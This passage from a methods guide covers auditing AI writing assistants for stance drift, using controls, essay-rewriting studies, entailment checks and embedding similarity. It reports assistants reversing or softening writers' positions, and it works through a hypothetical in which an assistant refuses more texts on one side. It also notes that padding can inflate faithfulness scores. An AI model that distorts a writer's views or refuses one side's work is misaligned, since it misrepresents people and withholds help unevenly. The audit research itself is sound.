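Leaving refusals out changes what the results measure. Suppose an assistant receives 100 texts for a policy and 100 against it. It edits all the supporting texts and changes the stance of 10. It refuses 30 of the opposing texts, edits the other 70 and changes the stance of 7. The drift rate among completed edits looks fair, at 10% on both sides, even though the assistant edited 90 supporting texts without changing their stance and only 63 opposing ones.

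Dropping edits that users reject has a similar effect. Röttger and colleagues left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those AI versions would probably never reach readers. Including them did not change the conclusions. An audit of the assistant itself should still count rejected edits, as it should flips, because they may include the most obvious misrepresentations of the writer. Acceptance also doesn't prove that an edit was faithful. Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, despite the distortions that readers perceived.

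### Three controls

An audit also needs texts for which testers know the right answer. The simplest control is an unchanged text, which testers submit to the instrument as if it were an edit. Any drift it reports is an error, and any flip is a false flip. The punctuation-only edits that help set the tolerance are more informative, because some instruments give identical texts identical scores and so always pass the unchanged-text test.

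The next control is a human copyedit. A professional editor receives the same text and request as the assistant, without knowing that the study concerns stance. The copyedit shows how much change the task calls for. If the instrument measures as much drift in the copyedits as in the assistant's edits, either the request encourages drift or the instrument is counting ordinary editing as drift. The writers can help determine which by saying whether the copyedit still expresses their view.

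The last control is a text whose stance the researchers have deliberately changed. For the minimum-wage sentence, changing "I still think we should do it" to "I still don't think we should do it" reverses the stance. Every instrument should detect this, and if one doesn't, its findings of no drift elsewhere are weak evidence. Subtler alterations, such as replacing the verdict with "there are arguments on both sides", show how small a change the instrument can detect. Researchers should hide all three controls among the real edits, particularly when people are rating them.

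### The self-driving car essays

The study by Abdulhai and colleagues shows why these choices matter. It used essays from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), which 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh, most of them students, wrote and revised before ChatGPT existed. Each person read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, wrote an opinion piece for or against them, and revised it after receiving an expert's comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

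Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They asked for five kinds of edit (general revision, minimal edit, grammar, completion and expansion), with and without the expert's comments. They compared the models' edits with the writers' own revisions.

The models changed the essays far more than the writers did. In plots of embeddings, human revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The researchers also compared word frequencies on a scale where 0 means no change. Human revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3, while general revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that changed meaning least, averaged 0.476. All three models cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions, whereas the writers typically changed each part of speech by less than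 5%.

Edits can move essays in the same direction in an embedding plot without changing their stance. Abdulhai and colleagues judged stance by reading examples, and concluded that the edits pulled essays toward support for self-driving cars. Some of their examples fit this well. One student concluded that the cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit made this "likely" and limited it to "the near term", and its minimal edit said that the cars "present serious trade-offs". But its general revision of the same essay still argued that the risks outweigh the advantages. The examples show that such drift happens, but they don't show how often.

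The finding about minimal edits needs the most caution. The paper presents it as evidence that models make large changes even when users ask for small ones, but the instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but otherwise invites a full rewrite. The grammar request was much closer to a real minimal edit, and its effects were much smaller. Without the expert's comments, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by an average of 0.039 in one embedding model, compared with 0.347 for its "minimal" edits. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 0.051 and 0.240.

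Adding the expert's comments made the grammar edits larger. Measured with a second embedding model, the average shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This is understandable, because the comments could concern the argument as well as the language, which gave the models conflicting instructions. The smaller numbers better represent what happens when someone asks only for a grammar check.

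Conflicting instructions may also have contributed to the grammar edit, quoted earlier, in which Claude Haiku reversed a student's premise about the drawbacks of self-driving cars. They don't excuse it, since no expert would have asked for a premise that contradicts the conclusion. The edited passage still says that America is not ready for self-driving cars, but its reason now supports the opposite view. Measuring only the conclusion's polarity would therefore miss the change. This makes the passage a good model for a control text deliberately altered to reverse a reason while keeping the conclusion intact.

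The human revisions also differ from a copyedit as a control, because the writers could change what they argued. In the first round of revision, Kashefi and colleagues counted 997 changes to content and 630 to surface features such as wording and grammar. Some writers changed their position. One first draft said the writer was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one, and the revision added that society should not popularize them at all. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft moved in the opposite direction, supporting "continued development and careful integration". Only the writer was entitled to change that opinion. Distance from the human revision therefore measures how far the assistant departed from what the writer would have done, which isn't the same as stance drift. The comparison does strengthen the finding about the overall size of the changes, because the models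 moved the essays further than people who were free to rework their arguments.

All 86 essays are about self-driving cars. If the edits make essays more favorable to these cars, the cause could be a preference for technology, a preference for optimism in general or a habit of adding balance. Mirrored pairs of essays on several topics could help separate these explanations.

### Neutral essays and heavy AI use

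Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, including 12 who declined to have the model generate any of the essay, and the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then labeled each essay as for, against or neutral.

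The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could be a rise from 20% to about 34%, or from 40% to about 68%. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another. Both are under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the main difficulty is how people came to be heavy users, and a low p-value doesn't resolve that.

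Participants were given access to AI at random, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Suppose half of all people are inclined to heavy use, and 68% of them would write a neutral essay with or without AI, compared with 12% of everyone else. Then 40% of essays in the group without AI would be neutral and 68% of those by heavy users would be, a relative increase of 70% even though AI had no effect.

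Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into groups before analyzing the results, which prevents them from choosing groups to suit the findings but doesn't make the groups comparable. They also found that light users' essays resembled those of the group without AI, both in embeddings and in the writers' own ratings. This is some evidence against a large difference between the types of people. The safest comparison would be between all 55 people with access and all 45 without, because those groups were assigned at random. It would measure the effect of offering the assistant rather than of using it, and that effect would probably be smaller.

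Another possible explanation for some of the neutral essays is that the model gave participants the balance they asked for. In the transcripts, one heavy user requested an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. Another requested an objective opening, then a subjective viewpoint, then a paragraph combining the two. The researchers inferred that the essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but this goes beyond the data, because the questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits and did not ask what participants thought about money and happiness. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model might label cautious, well-organized AI prose as neutral even when it takes a side.

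The result is still worth investigating, especially since Röttger and colleagues found the opposite, that AI made writers seem more extreme. The tasks may explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues always gave the models the writer's position in some form, whereas participants in the happiness study could give the model only the question, which can lead it to cover both sides. An experiment could test this by asking all participants for their opinion, having them write a draft, and then randomly assigning them to receive no edit, a grammar edit, a polish or an essay that the model writes from the question alone.

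## Checking whether original and edit entail each other

If an edit keeps a text's meaning, readers should be able to infer each version from the other. Natural language inference (NLI) models make it easy to check this for thousands of pairs.

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) uses a description of the Apollo 11 moon landing as an example premise. A paraphrase about astronauts gathering moon rocks is entailment, a version in which they land on Mars is contradiction, and a claim about airline safety is neutral. "Neutral" means only that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so two strong opinions on unrelated subjects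 are a neutral pair.

Developers usually start with a general language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and train it further to predict human labels on pairs of texts. For MNLI, a popular training set, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit each label. The labels follow everyday judgment rather than strict logic, which is close to Burnham's standard of what a reader would infer is most likely true. The resulting models can be small. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses one with 435 million parameters that needs less than a gigabyte of memory on a consumer graphics card.

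### Why one direction is not enough

In *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, Nighojkar and Licato (2021) treat two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other, a relation they call mutual implication. They reason that a statement's meaning lies in what people can infer from it and what people can infer it from, so two statements with the same meaning must share both.

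The forward check uses the original as the premise and the edit as the hypothesis. If it fails, the edit probably adds or strengthens a claim. The backward check swaps them, and a failure suggests that the edit dropped or weakened a claim. Softening "We must raise the minimum wage now" to "On balance I would raise the minimum wage" passes the forward check, because someone who accepts the first statement should accept the second, but it fails the backward check.

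The table shows the results of applying strict entailment by hand to the five edits of "Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it."

| Edit | Original entails edit? | Edit entails original? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New punctuation | Yes | Yes | Nothing of substance |
| (b) "will cost jobs" | No, "probably" doesn't guarantee "will" | Yes | Strengthened forecast |
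| (c) "I think we should raise the minimum wage." | Yes | No, the forecast is missing | Dropped concession |
| (d) "There are good arguments on both sides" | No | No | Replaced position |
| (e) "so I don't think we should do it" | No, contradiction | No, contradiction | Reversed verdict |

Edit (d) is the least obvious case. The writer concedes that the policy has a drawback, which is an argument against it, but someone can concede that without thinking the other side has a good case. In the other direction, a person who sees good arguments on both sides may have no view on the policy.

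Only (a) passes both checks, so a test that reports only pass or fail groups (c), where the writer still backs the policy, with (e), where the writer opposes it. Reporting contradiction separately from neutral distinguishes the two, because only (e) contradicts the original. Distinguishing (c) from (d) also requires reporting which direction of entailment failed.

### Longer texts

Most NLI training examples pair one sentence with another, and the models become unreliable on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a short news story and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the story. An NLI model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Comparing one pair of sentences at a time gave the unsupported sentence a best score of only 0.04.

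Their method was built for summaries, where only the forward direction matters. Adapted to edits, it works like this:

1. Split both versions into sentences, or into atomic claims, which are short statements that each assert one thing.
2. Score every claim in the edit against every sentence of the original, and keep the highest entailment score for each claim. Record the highest contradiction score separately.
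3. Swap the versions and repeat, so that every claim in the original has a score against the edit.
4. Combine the scores within each direction, and report the two directions separately.

There are several ways to do the last step. The first column of numbers below uses the best scores from the SummaC example (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04). The second uses invented scores for a longer text, with nine claims at 0.98 and one at 0.04.

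| Rule | Three claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Share of claims above 0.5 | 67% | 90% |

The mean and the share both improve as the text gets longer, even though a single unsupported claim is just as bad in a long text as in a short one. This matters for opinion pieces, where the verdict may be one sentence in thirty. The minimum doesn't have this weakness, but a single mistake by the model can determine it. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of faithful claims, and its errors are independent, a text of 20 faithful claims has a 64% chance of at least one rejection.

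On six collections of summaries, Laban and colleagues found that the mean worked best. It reached 72.1% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, compared with 68.8% for the minimum. But summaries are short, and the test counted every inconsistency equally, so this result doesn't establish which works better for stance. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose a stricter rule, which marks the whole text as unfaithful if even one claim has more evidence against it than for it. On news summaries with human labels, their method found at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 52% for a whole-document check. However, between 36% and 42% of the summaries their method flagged were faithful, compared with 17% for the whole-document check. Their method also divided the source differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came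 from the stricter rule.

For an audit, it seems best to use the strict rule to choose edits for people to read, and to report the share of supported claims as the measure. The share is easy to interpret because it measures how much of the edit came from the original or, in the other direction, how much of the original survived.

### What splitting breaks

Argumentative writing often states a view in order to reject it, as in "Some economists say we shouldn't raise the minimum wage. I think we should." The second sentence is in tension with the first, so a claim-by-claim check could report a contradiction between this text and an identical copy. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares two rules for handling such conflicts when checking a claim against a reference. Under the conservative rule, any contradicting sentence outweighs all the supporting ones. The other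 rule averages the scores of the sentences that aren't neutral. The conservative rule is reasonable when the reference is an encyclopedia article, but a poor fit for an essay that quotes its opponents. Running unchanged texts through the whole procedure shows how often it reports false contradictions.

Splitting a text into claims can also separate pronouns from the nouns they refer to. In the running example, it leaves "I still think we should do it" without showing what "it" is. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the main weakness of their system, because a pronoun separated from its noun produces false contradictions. They instruct the splitting model to copy claims word for word, which stops it from silently correcting them. Letting it replace "it" with "raise the minimum wage" would fix the pronoun, but would also add a second AI rewrite to a test of AI rewriting, so people should check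 a sample of those rewrites.

Splitting also discards the words that connect claims. "It will eliminate jobs, but we should do it" and "it will eliminate jobs, so we shouldn't" contain the same claim about jobs, but it is a concession in the first and a reason in the second. A similar loss of context may explain a result in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025), which checked AI-written explanations of product recommendations. Comparing pairs of statements with an NLI model ranked the systems differently from using an LLM to compare each statement with the full reference text, and the LLM's results were more stable.

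Finally, when an editor merges two sentences, neither original sentence may be enough to entail the result, even if both together are. Laban and colleagues tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks and scored 74.7%, against 74.4% with single sentences. This gain is negligible for summaries but might be larger for polished prose, where merging is routine. Oukelmoun and colleagues cover more cases by dividing the source at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteen pieces, and keeping the best match.

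### How closely the scores follow human judgment

The best evidence on rewriting comes from the Mutual Implication Score, which combines NLI predictions in both directions. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) tested it on informal sentences rewritten formally, a task close to polishing. The score's correlation with human ratings of preserved content was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, where 1 would mean that it ranked the rewrites exactly as people did. A correlation in that range is high enough to compare assistants over many edits, but the score would still put many individual edits in the wrong order.

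Nighojkar and Licato paid people to write paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the structure, and used an NLI model to decide which attempts succeeded. The model accepted 65% of 5,007 attempts. Because the labels came from the model, the study can't show how often people would agree with them.

For summaries, the best version of SummaC learned from the full distribution of sentence scores instead of only the highest. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy against human labels, so it was still wrong about a quarter of the time, averaged over the two classes. Whole-document NLI reached 61.3%, and guessing would give 50%.

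More recent work still splits texts into claims but changes the other steps. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 correct answers and made four increasingly false versions of each. They then measured how consistently scores fell as the answers became more false, using a correlation for which −1 is perfect. Systems that split texts into claims and tested them for entailment scored between −0.94 and −0.96, while LLMs that rated each answer with a single prompt scored between −0.70 and −0.86. RAGAS, one of the claim-splitting systems, checks both directions by combining the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers.

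That gap probably overstates the advantage today, because the LLM judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. In *DocScope* (2026), newer judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with people on factual consistency at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Researchers could also combine the approaches by having a strong LLM label the entailment of each claim. RAGAS already uses an LLM for this step.

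Human readers don't all apply the same standard either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged whether rewrites of scientific claims kept their meaning. The share of rewrites they marked as changed ranged from 4.7% to 32.7%, depending on the researcher.

### Where NLI models go wrong

Average accuracy says little about the particular mistakes that matter for edits, and some of these mistakes could bias an audit in one direction.

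**Word overlap.** An edit usually shares most of its words with the original, and this overlap can lead NLI models to predict entailment where there is none. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test for this called HANS, built from pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The words match, but the first sentence doesn't entail the second. BERT, trained on MNLI, got 0% of these swaps right. MNLI encouraged the error, because 2,158 of its pairs fit the rule that a hypothesis made of the premise's words is entailed, and only 261 break it.

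Newer NLI models are trained on more varied data and should do better, but MNLI-trained models are still in use, including in the 2026 work on conformal factuality. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) removed suspected cues from sentence pairs without changing how the two sentences were related, then measured how much the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested and RoBERTa on six. Correcting for these cues partly fixed the problem, raising accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. Larger models may have a related weakness, since *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tended to do worse on inference pairs when the sentences were longer and shared fewer words. An audit could therefore miss changes in light edits and report false ones in heavy rewrites.

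**Negation.** "We should raise the minimum wage" and "We should not leave the minimum wage this low" take the same side, but a model that associates "not" with contradiction may wrongly report that the stance has flipped. McCoy and colleagues explain how a model could learn this association from MNLI. About half of the 261 exceptions in MNLI have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by learning that negation means contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of a contradiction label in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. BERT exploited cues for contradiction but RoBERTa did not, so the chosen model needs to be tested for this fault.

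**Hedges, conditions and quantifiers.** The everyday standard of entailment is part of the problem with hedges, because it only requires that a reader would infer that the second statement is most likely true. A reader told that a raise will probably cost some jobs would infer that it most likely will, so a model that accepts edit (b) may be doing what its training rewarded. Conditions are a clearer failure. "If small firms get help, we should raise the minimum wage" doesn't entail "We should raise the minimum wage", but BERT got 0% right on HANS pairs with this structure.

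The better evidence on quantifiers such as "all" and "some" comes from tests of LLMs. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 LLMs on syllogisms, and six judged logical validity correctly more than 95% of the time. A strong LLM can probably tell "some jobs" from "all jobs" if the prompt asks for strict logic, but these results don't show whether it would detect an edit that only deletes "some".

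**Irony.** The sarcastic tweet about the book signing and a courteous rewrite of it could pass in both directions if the model treats the praise as literal. The NLI model that Nighojkar and Licato used made a similar mistake with an idiom, accepting that "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" entail each other. Idioms aren't irony, but both require the reader to know that the words mean something else. The plain restatements that Oprea and Magdy collected from sarcastic writers can be used to test a model directly. A usable model should find that the tweet entails its writer's own explanation of it.

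**Background knowledge.** Suppose an edit changes "cost some jobs" to "hurt low-paid workers". An opponent of the policy may think the second follows from the first, but a supporter would answer that higher wages could outweigh the lost jobs. As *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) explains, natural language inference (NLI) labels depend on knowledge of the world as well as word meanings, and in politics the two sides disagree about what counts as knowledge. An NLI model that assumes the lost jobs outweigh the higher wages would label the edit as entailed, even though it adds a contested claim.

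Models also make errors because they lack background knowledge. The model in Nighojkar and Licato's study, for example, rejected a paraphrase that added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". This is the safer of the two errors for an audit of stance. The syllogism results suggest that LLMs can ignore plausibility to some extent, since their answers matched logical validity 81.7% of the time and the believability of the conclusion only 56.2% of the time.

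Splitting long documents solves most of the problems caused by their length. Using a model trained only on MNLI, Laban and colleagues scored 56.4% on full texts and 73.5% after splitting. A model also trained on factual revisions scored 72.1% on full texts, so length hurt it much less. But Gharsallah and colleagues report that adding empty sentences, such as ones beginning "the document discusses", can make some specialized entailment models give higher scores. An assistant could therefore look more faithful just by padding the text.

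A rhetorical question such as "Who can raise a family on the minimum wage?" makes a point without asserting anything, so strictly speaking it entails nothing. Changing it to "Nobody can raise a family on the minimum wage" keeps the point but should fail the check that the original entails the edit. An edit to "Can people raise a family on the minimum wage?" uses nearly the same words but turns the point into a real question. NLI models return a label regardless. Nighojkar and Licato's model labeled "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?" as entailing each other, though the researchers noted that neither question can be true or false. Converting rhetorical questions to statements before scoring makes the test meaningful, but someone has to decide which questions are rhetorical.

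### Same content, different stance

Even a perfect NLI model would measure entailment rather than stance. If an argument about the minimum wage begins "As I told my neighbor yesterday" and the edit cuts those words, the backward check fails even though the writer's opinion is unchanged. Shortening a text almost always removes some detail, so an audit that equates failed entailment with drift would flag assistants for making cuts that users requested.

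The opposite error is harder to notice. Two-way entailment can't detect a change that is only in emphasis. For example, an edit might reorder the running example to read, "I still think we should raise the minimum wage, but it will probably cost some jobs." Both versions make the same two claims, and each entails the other. But the original ends with the writer's support for the raise and the edit ends with the job losses, so readers may well perceive weaker support in the edit.

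### Testing a stance statement instead

A more direct method is to write the stance as a hypothesis, such as "The writer supports raising the minimum wage", and test each version against it separately. In a check by hand, the original and edits (a), (b) and (c) all entail this statement, edit (d) neither entails nor contradicts it, and edit (e) contradicts it. The harmless deletion about the neighbor no longer affects the result. Adding the hypotheses "The writer opposes raising the minimum wage" and "The writer takes no side on raising the minimum wage" helps distinguish a balanced text from one that has lost its opinion, since only the balanced text should entail the last statement.

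This turns the NLI model into a stance classifier that needs no training examples for the topic, but as with other stance classifiers, someone must still name the target in advance. A second statement, "The writer is certain that raising the minimum wage will cost jobs", could catch edit (b), but only if the researcher thought to include it.

Entailment labels also largely fail to capture intensity. "We must raise the minimum wage now" and "On balance I would raise the minimum wage" both entail support. A fall in the entailment probability from 0.98 to 0.80 is not reliable evidence of softer support, because the probability measures the model's confidence in its label, and an unusual phrase could lower it just as easily. Statements such as "The writer strongly supports raising the minimum wage" test intensity explicitly, although readers may disagree about where "strongly" begins. Like the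 editing requests, each statement needs several phrasings, including ones that share few words with the texts, because shared words may lead the model to judge that "I can't support raising the minimum wage" entails "The writer supports raising the minimum wage".

The most serious problem with using a statement about the conclusion is that it leaves out the argument, so it would miss the premise that Claude Haiku reversed in the self-driving car essay. The claim-by-claim check might find the reversal, provided the model doesn't overlook it because so few words changed.

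## Comparing texts by embedding similarity

Checking a long essay claim by claim can take hundreds of entailment comparisons. Embedding similarity takes only one, between the lists of numbers that represent the two versions. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely adopted ways to measure similarity of meaning. But the score depends mostly on a text's topic, so it may change little when an edit reverses the opinion and keeps the topic the same.

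### From text to a similarity score

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, then combines these lists, often by averaging, into one list for the whole text. This list, called the embedding, usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers. The numbers work like coordinates that define an arrow pointing in some direction.

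Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates of two embedding vectors, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

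In a simplified embedding with two coordinates, the first could measure how much a text is about the minimum wage, and the second could be positive for texts that support a raise and negative for texts that oppose it. Suppose the original is at (4, 1) and an edit that reverses its stance is at (4, −1). Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which here is (16 − 1)/(√17 × √17) = 15/17, or 0.88. An edit that makes the original neutral, at (4, 0), scores 0.97. The reversed edit still scores high because the shared subject contributes 16/17 to its score, while the opposite stance subtracts only 1/17.

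The coordinates of real embeddings aren't labeled this neatly, but *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) divides the cosine in the same way. One part comes from stance and values, and the other from everything else, including wording and style. The formula weights both parts equally, so the part that differs more between texts determines which pair looks closer.

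BERTScore, a popular variant, keeps the token embeddings separate. It matches each token in the edit to the most similar token in the original and averages the similarities (precision), does the same in the other direction (recall), and combines the two averages. Low precision suggests added content, and low recall suggests deleted content. Averaging can still hide a reversal of stance. If 19 of an edit's 20 tokens have matches at 0.98 and an added "not" has a best match of 0.50, precision is 0.96. The other tokens' embeddings do little to reveal the reversal. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2022), in *One Word, Two Sides*, compared the embeddings of words such as "animal" when used by people who would abolish zoos and by people who would not, and found only small differences.

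### Why opposite opinions end up close together

Embedding models learn the meanings of words from their contexts. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* that this makes the models insensitive to negation and antonyms. For example, "raise the minimum wage" and "cut the minimum wage" appear in articles about the same debate, surrounded by similar words.

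Later training often strengthens the effect. Blair and colleagues point out that developers mainly train and test these models on tasks such as search, which reward grouping texts that discuss the same topic or answer a similar query. This makes sense for a search engine, since someone looking up the minimum wage may want both sides.

The human ratings used to test similarity also prioritize topic. On the scale Cao describes, 0 means two texts are on different topics, and 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The scale has no separate rule for a sentence and its negation, which share a topic and nearly all their details.

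### Scores for opposed and equivalent texts

The table compares how similar several models found a sentence to an opposed version and to a version that keeps its position.

| Test and model | Original | Opposed version | Equivalent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, MPNet | "Global warming is real." | Calls it a hoax: 0.81 | Says there is no doubt it is real: 0.78 |
| Blair and colleagues, Sentence-T5-XL | Something should be legal, and religion has no place in politics | Changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place": 0.87 | Says in other words that laws should stay secular: 0.82 |
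| Cao, GTE-base | "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | Adds a negation: 0.94 | Paraphrases it: 0.82 |
| Cao, E5-base | The same polar bear sentence | Adds a negation: 0.97 | Paraphrases it: 0.94 |

The opposed version scores higher in every row. Cao tested nine models on the polar bear sentence. Eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

Single examples can exaggerate the problem. Cao also compared thousands of sentences with automatically negated copies and with other sentences that people had rated for similarity. When people rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed them closer together than the original and its negation in 77% of cases. When people rated the two sentences as somewhat less similar, the negation was closer about half the time. Embeddings from current models do reflect negation, but a moderate rewording can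 change them more than negation does.

Blair and colleagues tested more directly whether embedding models separate opposed opinions. They used 875 comments that people had written for surveys and online deliberations, on subjects including abortion and Seattle's minimum wage. GPT-4o rewrote each comment twice, first keeping the opinion but changing the vocabulary, then keeping the vocabulary but reversing the opinion. A model passed on a comment if it placed the original closer to the version with the same opinion. Guessing would score 50%, but Sentence-T5-XL scored 48%, E5-large 27%, MPNet 8% and BGE-large 6%.

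The researchers designed these comparisons to be difficult. On people's real reactions to one another's comments, the same models scored 58–65%. People who agree often use similar words, so similarity predicts agreement to some extent. Edits are closer to the difficult test, because an edit shares vocabulary with the original whether or not it keeps the opinion. Ranking edits by cosine similarity could therefore place a light edit that adds one "not" above a thorough rewrite that fully preserves the opinion.

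### Models trained to separate opinions

Several groups have retrained embedding models to distinguish stance. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, retrained theirs on arguments for and against controversial claims. Blair and colleagues tested a stance-aware model from this line of work and found that it correctly predicted reactions to comments about Seattle's minimum wage 68% of the time, compared with 54–61% for four general models. But its average over 11 datasets was 58.5%, below the 65.2% of Sentence-T5-XL.

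Blair and colleagues trained their own version of Sentence-T5-XL on synthetic comments rewritten in the same two ways. Its accuracy on the difficult test rose from 48% to 80%, but on real reactions it rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%. The smaller gain is probably closer to what the model would achieve on new material, because the same prompt produced both the training rewrites and the difficult test.

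Retraining can also remove information that an audit needs. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet to separate sentences from their negations, which lowered the similarity of the "hoax" sentence from 0.81 to 0.39. But they also trained it to match hedged sentences with unhedged ones, such as "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school". The model may therefore be less likely to detect edit (b), which deletes "probably" from the forecast about jobs. Researchers who use a stance-aware model need to check which sentence pairs its developers counted as matches.

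### What high similarity shows about polished text

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, asked whether AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish or rewrite texts that included stories, news articles, research abstracts and speeches from the US Congress. They compared each original with its rewrite using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and they concluded that the rewrites kept the core content.

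Four of the researchers also rated how similar the information was in 20 pairs, on a scale from 1 (mostly different) to 3 (only minor differences). The average rating was 2.97, and the raters agreed closely (Gwet's AC1 = 0.947).

This is reasonable evidence that the rewrites stayed on topic and kept most of the information, but much weaker evidence that they preserved stance. All 20 pairs came from a Reddit forum for creative stories, and one published sample describes a narrator strapped to a wooden chair. An assistant can retell that scene faithfully without having to preserve a position on a policy. The rating scale is also too coarse for small changes in stance, because a rater could reasonably treat a deleted "probably" as a minor difference and give the pair a 3.

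Twenty pairs are also too few to rule out occasional flips. Even if none of 20 political texts flipped, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Even with a larger sample, cosine similarity would not show which way an edit moved a text's stance. In the two-coordinate example, suppose an assistant moves every text by 0.5 toward opposing the raise. A supporter's text moves from (4, 1) to (4, 0.5), and an opponent's from (4, −1) to (4, −1.5). Both edits have a similarity of 0.99 to their originals, but they would also score 0.99 if the assistant had moved the two texts by 0.5 in opposite directions.

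Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their speeches, then applied them to AI rewrites of the same speeches. The classifiers labeled speakers as Democrats more often after rewriting, even when the speaker was a Republican. They could be responding to changes in style rather than opinion. But cosine similarity was high across all the collections, including the speeches, so high similarity can occur alongside a consistent shift in a politically relevant measure.

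### Similarity, edit distance and an LLM judge

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool that makes changes intended to preserve a text's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. In one validation test, Llama 3.3 70B judged directly whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. Tran compared these judgments with cosine similarity and with normalized edit distance, which measures how much of the surface text has changed.

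Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, and edit distance had one of −0.37. Tran calls edit distance "nearly orthogonal" to the judge, meaning almost unrelated, and pairs it with cosine similarity because it adds separate information. A correlation of −0.37 is stronger than "nearly orthogonal" suggests, since larger changes tended to get worse verdicts. Still, edit distance accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in the judge's rankings, compared with about a third for cosine similarity.

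The 0.57 suggests that cosine similarity carries some information about meaning, but it is too low for cosine to replace the judge. It probably also overstates how well cosine would rank edits in a political audit. Tran's examples are short and not political, and their edits range from changed capital letters to full paraphrases. Polished versions of opinion pieces would differ less from one another and be harder to rank. The judge is also imperfect. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to be a different question.

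Edit distance makes a high cosine similarity easier to interpret. High similarity is almost guaranteed if few characters changed, so it provides little information in that case. But if an assistant rewrote most of the text and similarity stayed high, the edit probably preserved at least the subject and much of the content.

### Why no single cutoff works

A single cutoff score, such as 0.95, can't reliably identify faithful edits across models, because models use different parts of the scale. When people rated two sentences as very dissimilar, scores from most of the models Cao tested fell between 0.2 and 0.8, while scores from the E5 models fell between 0.6 and 1. In the polar bear test, the negated sentence scored at least 0.95 with six of the nine models. The ada-002 model was not among them, so its scores need their own comparison with reversed texts.

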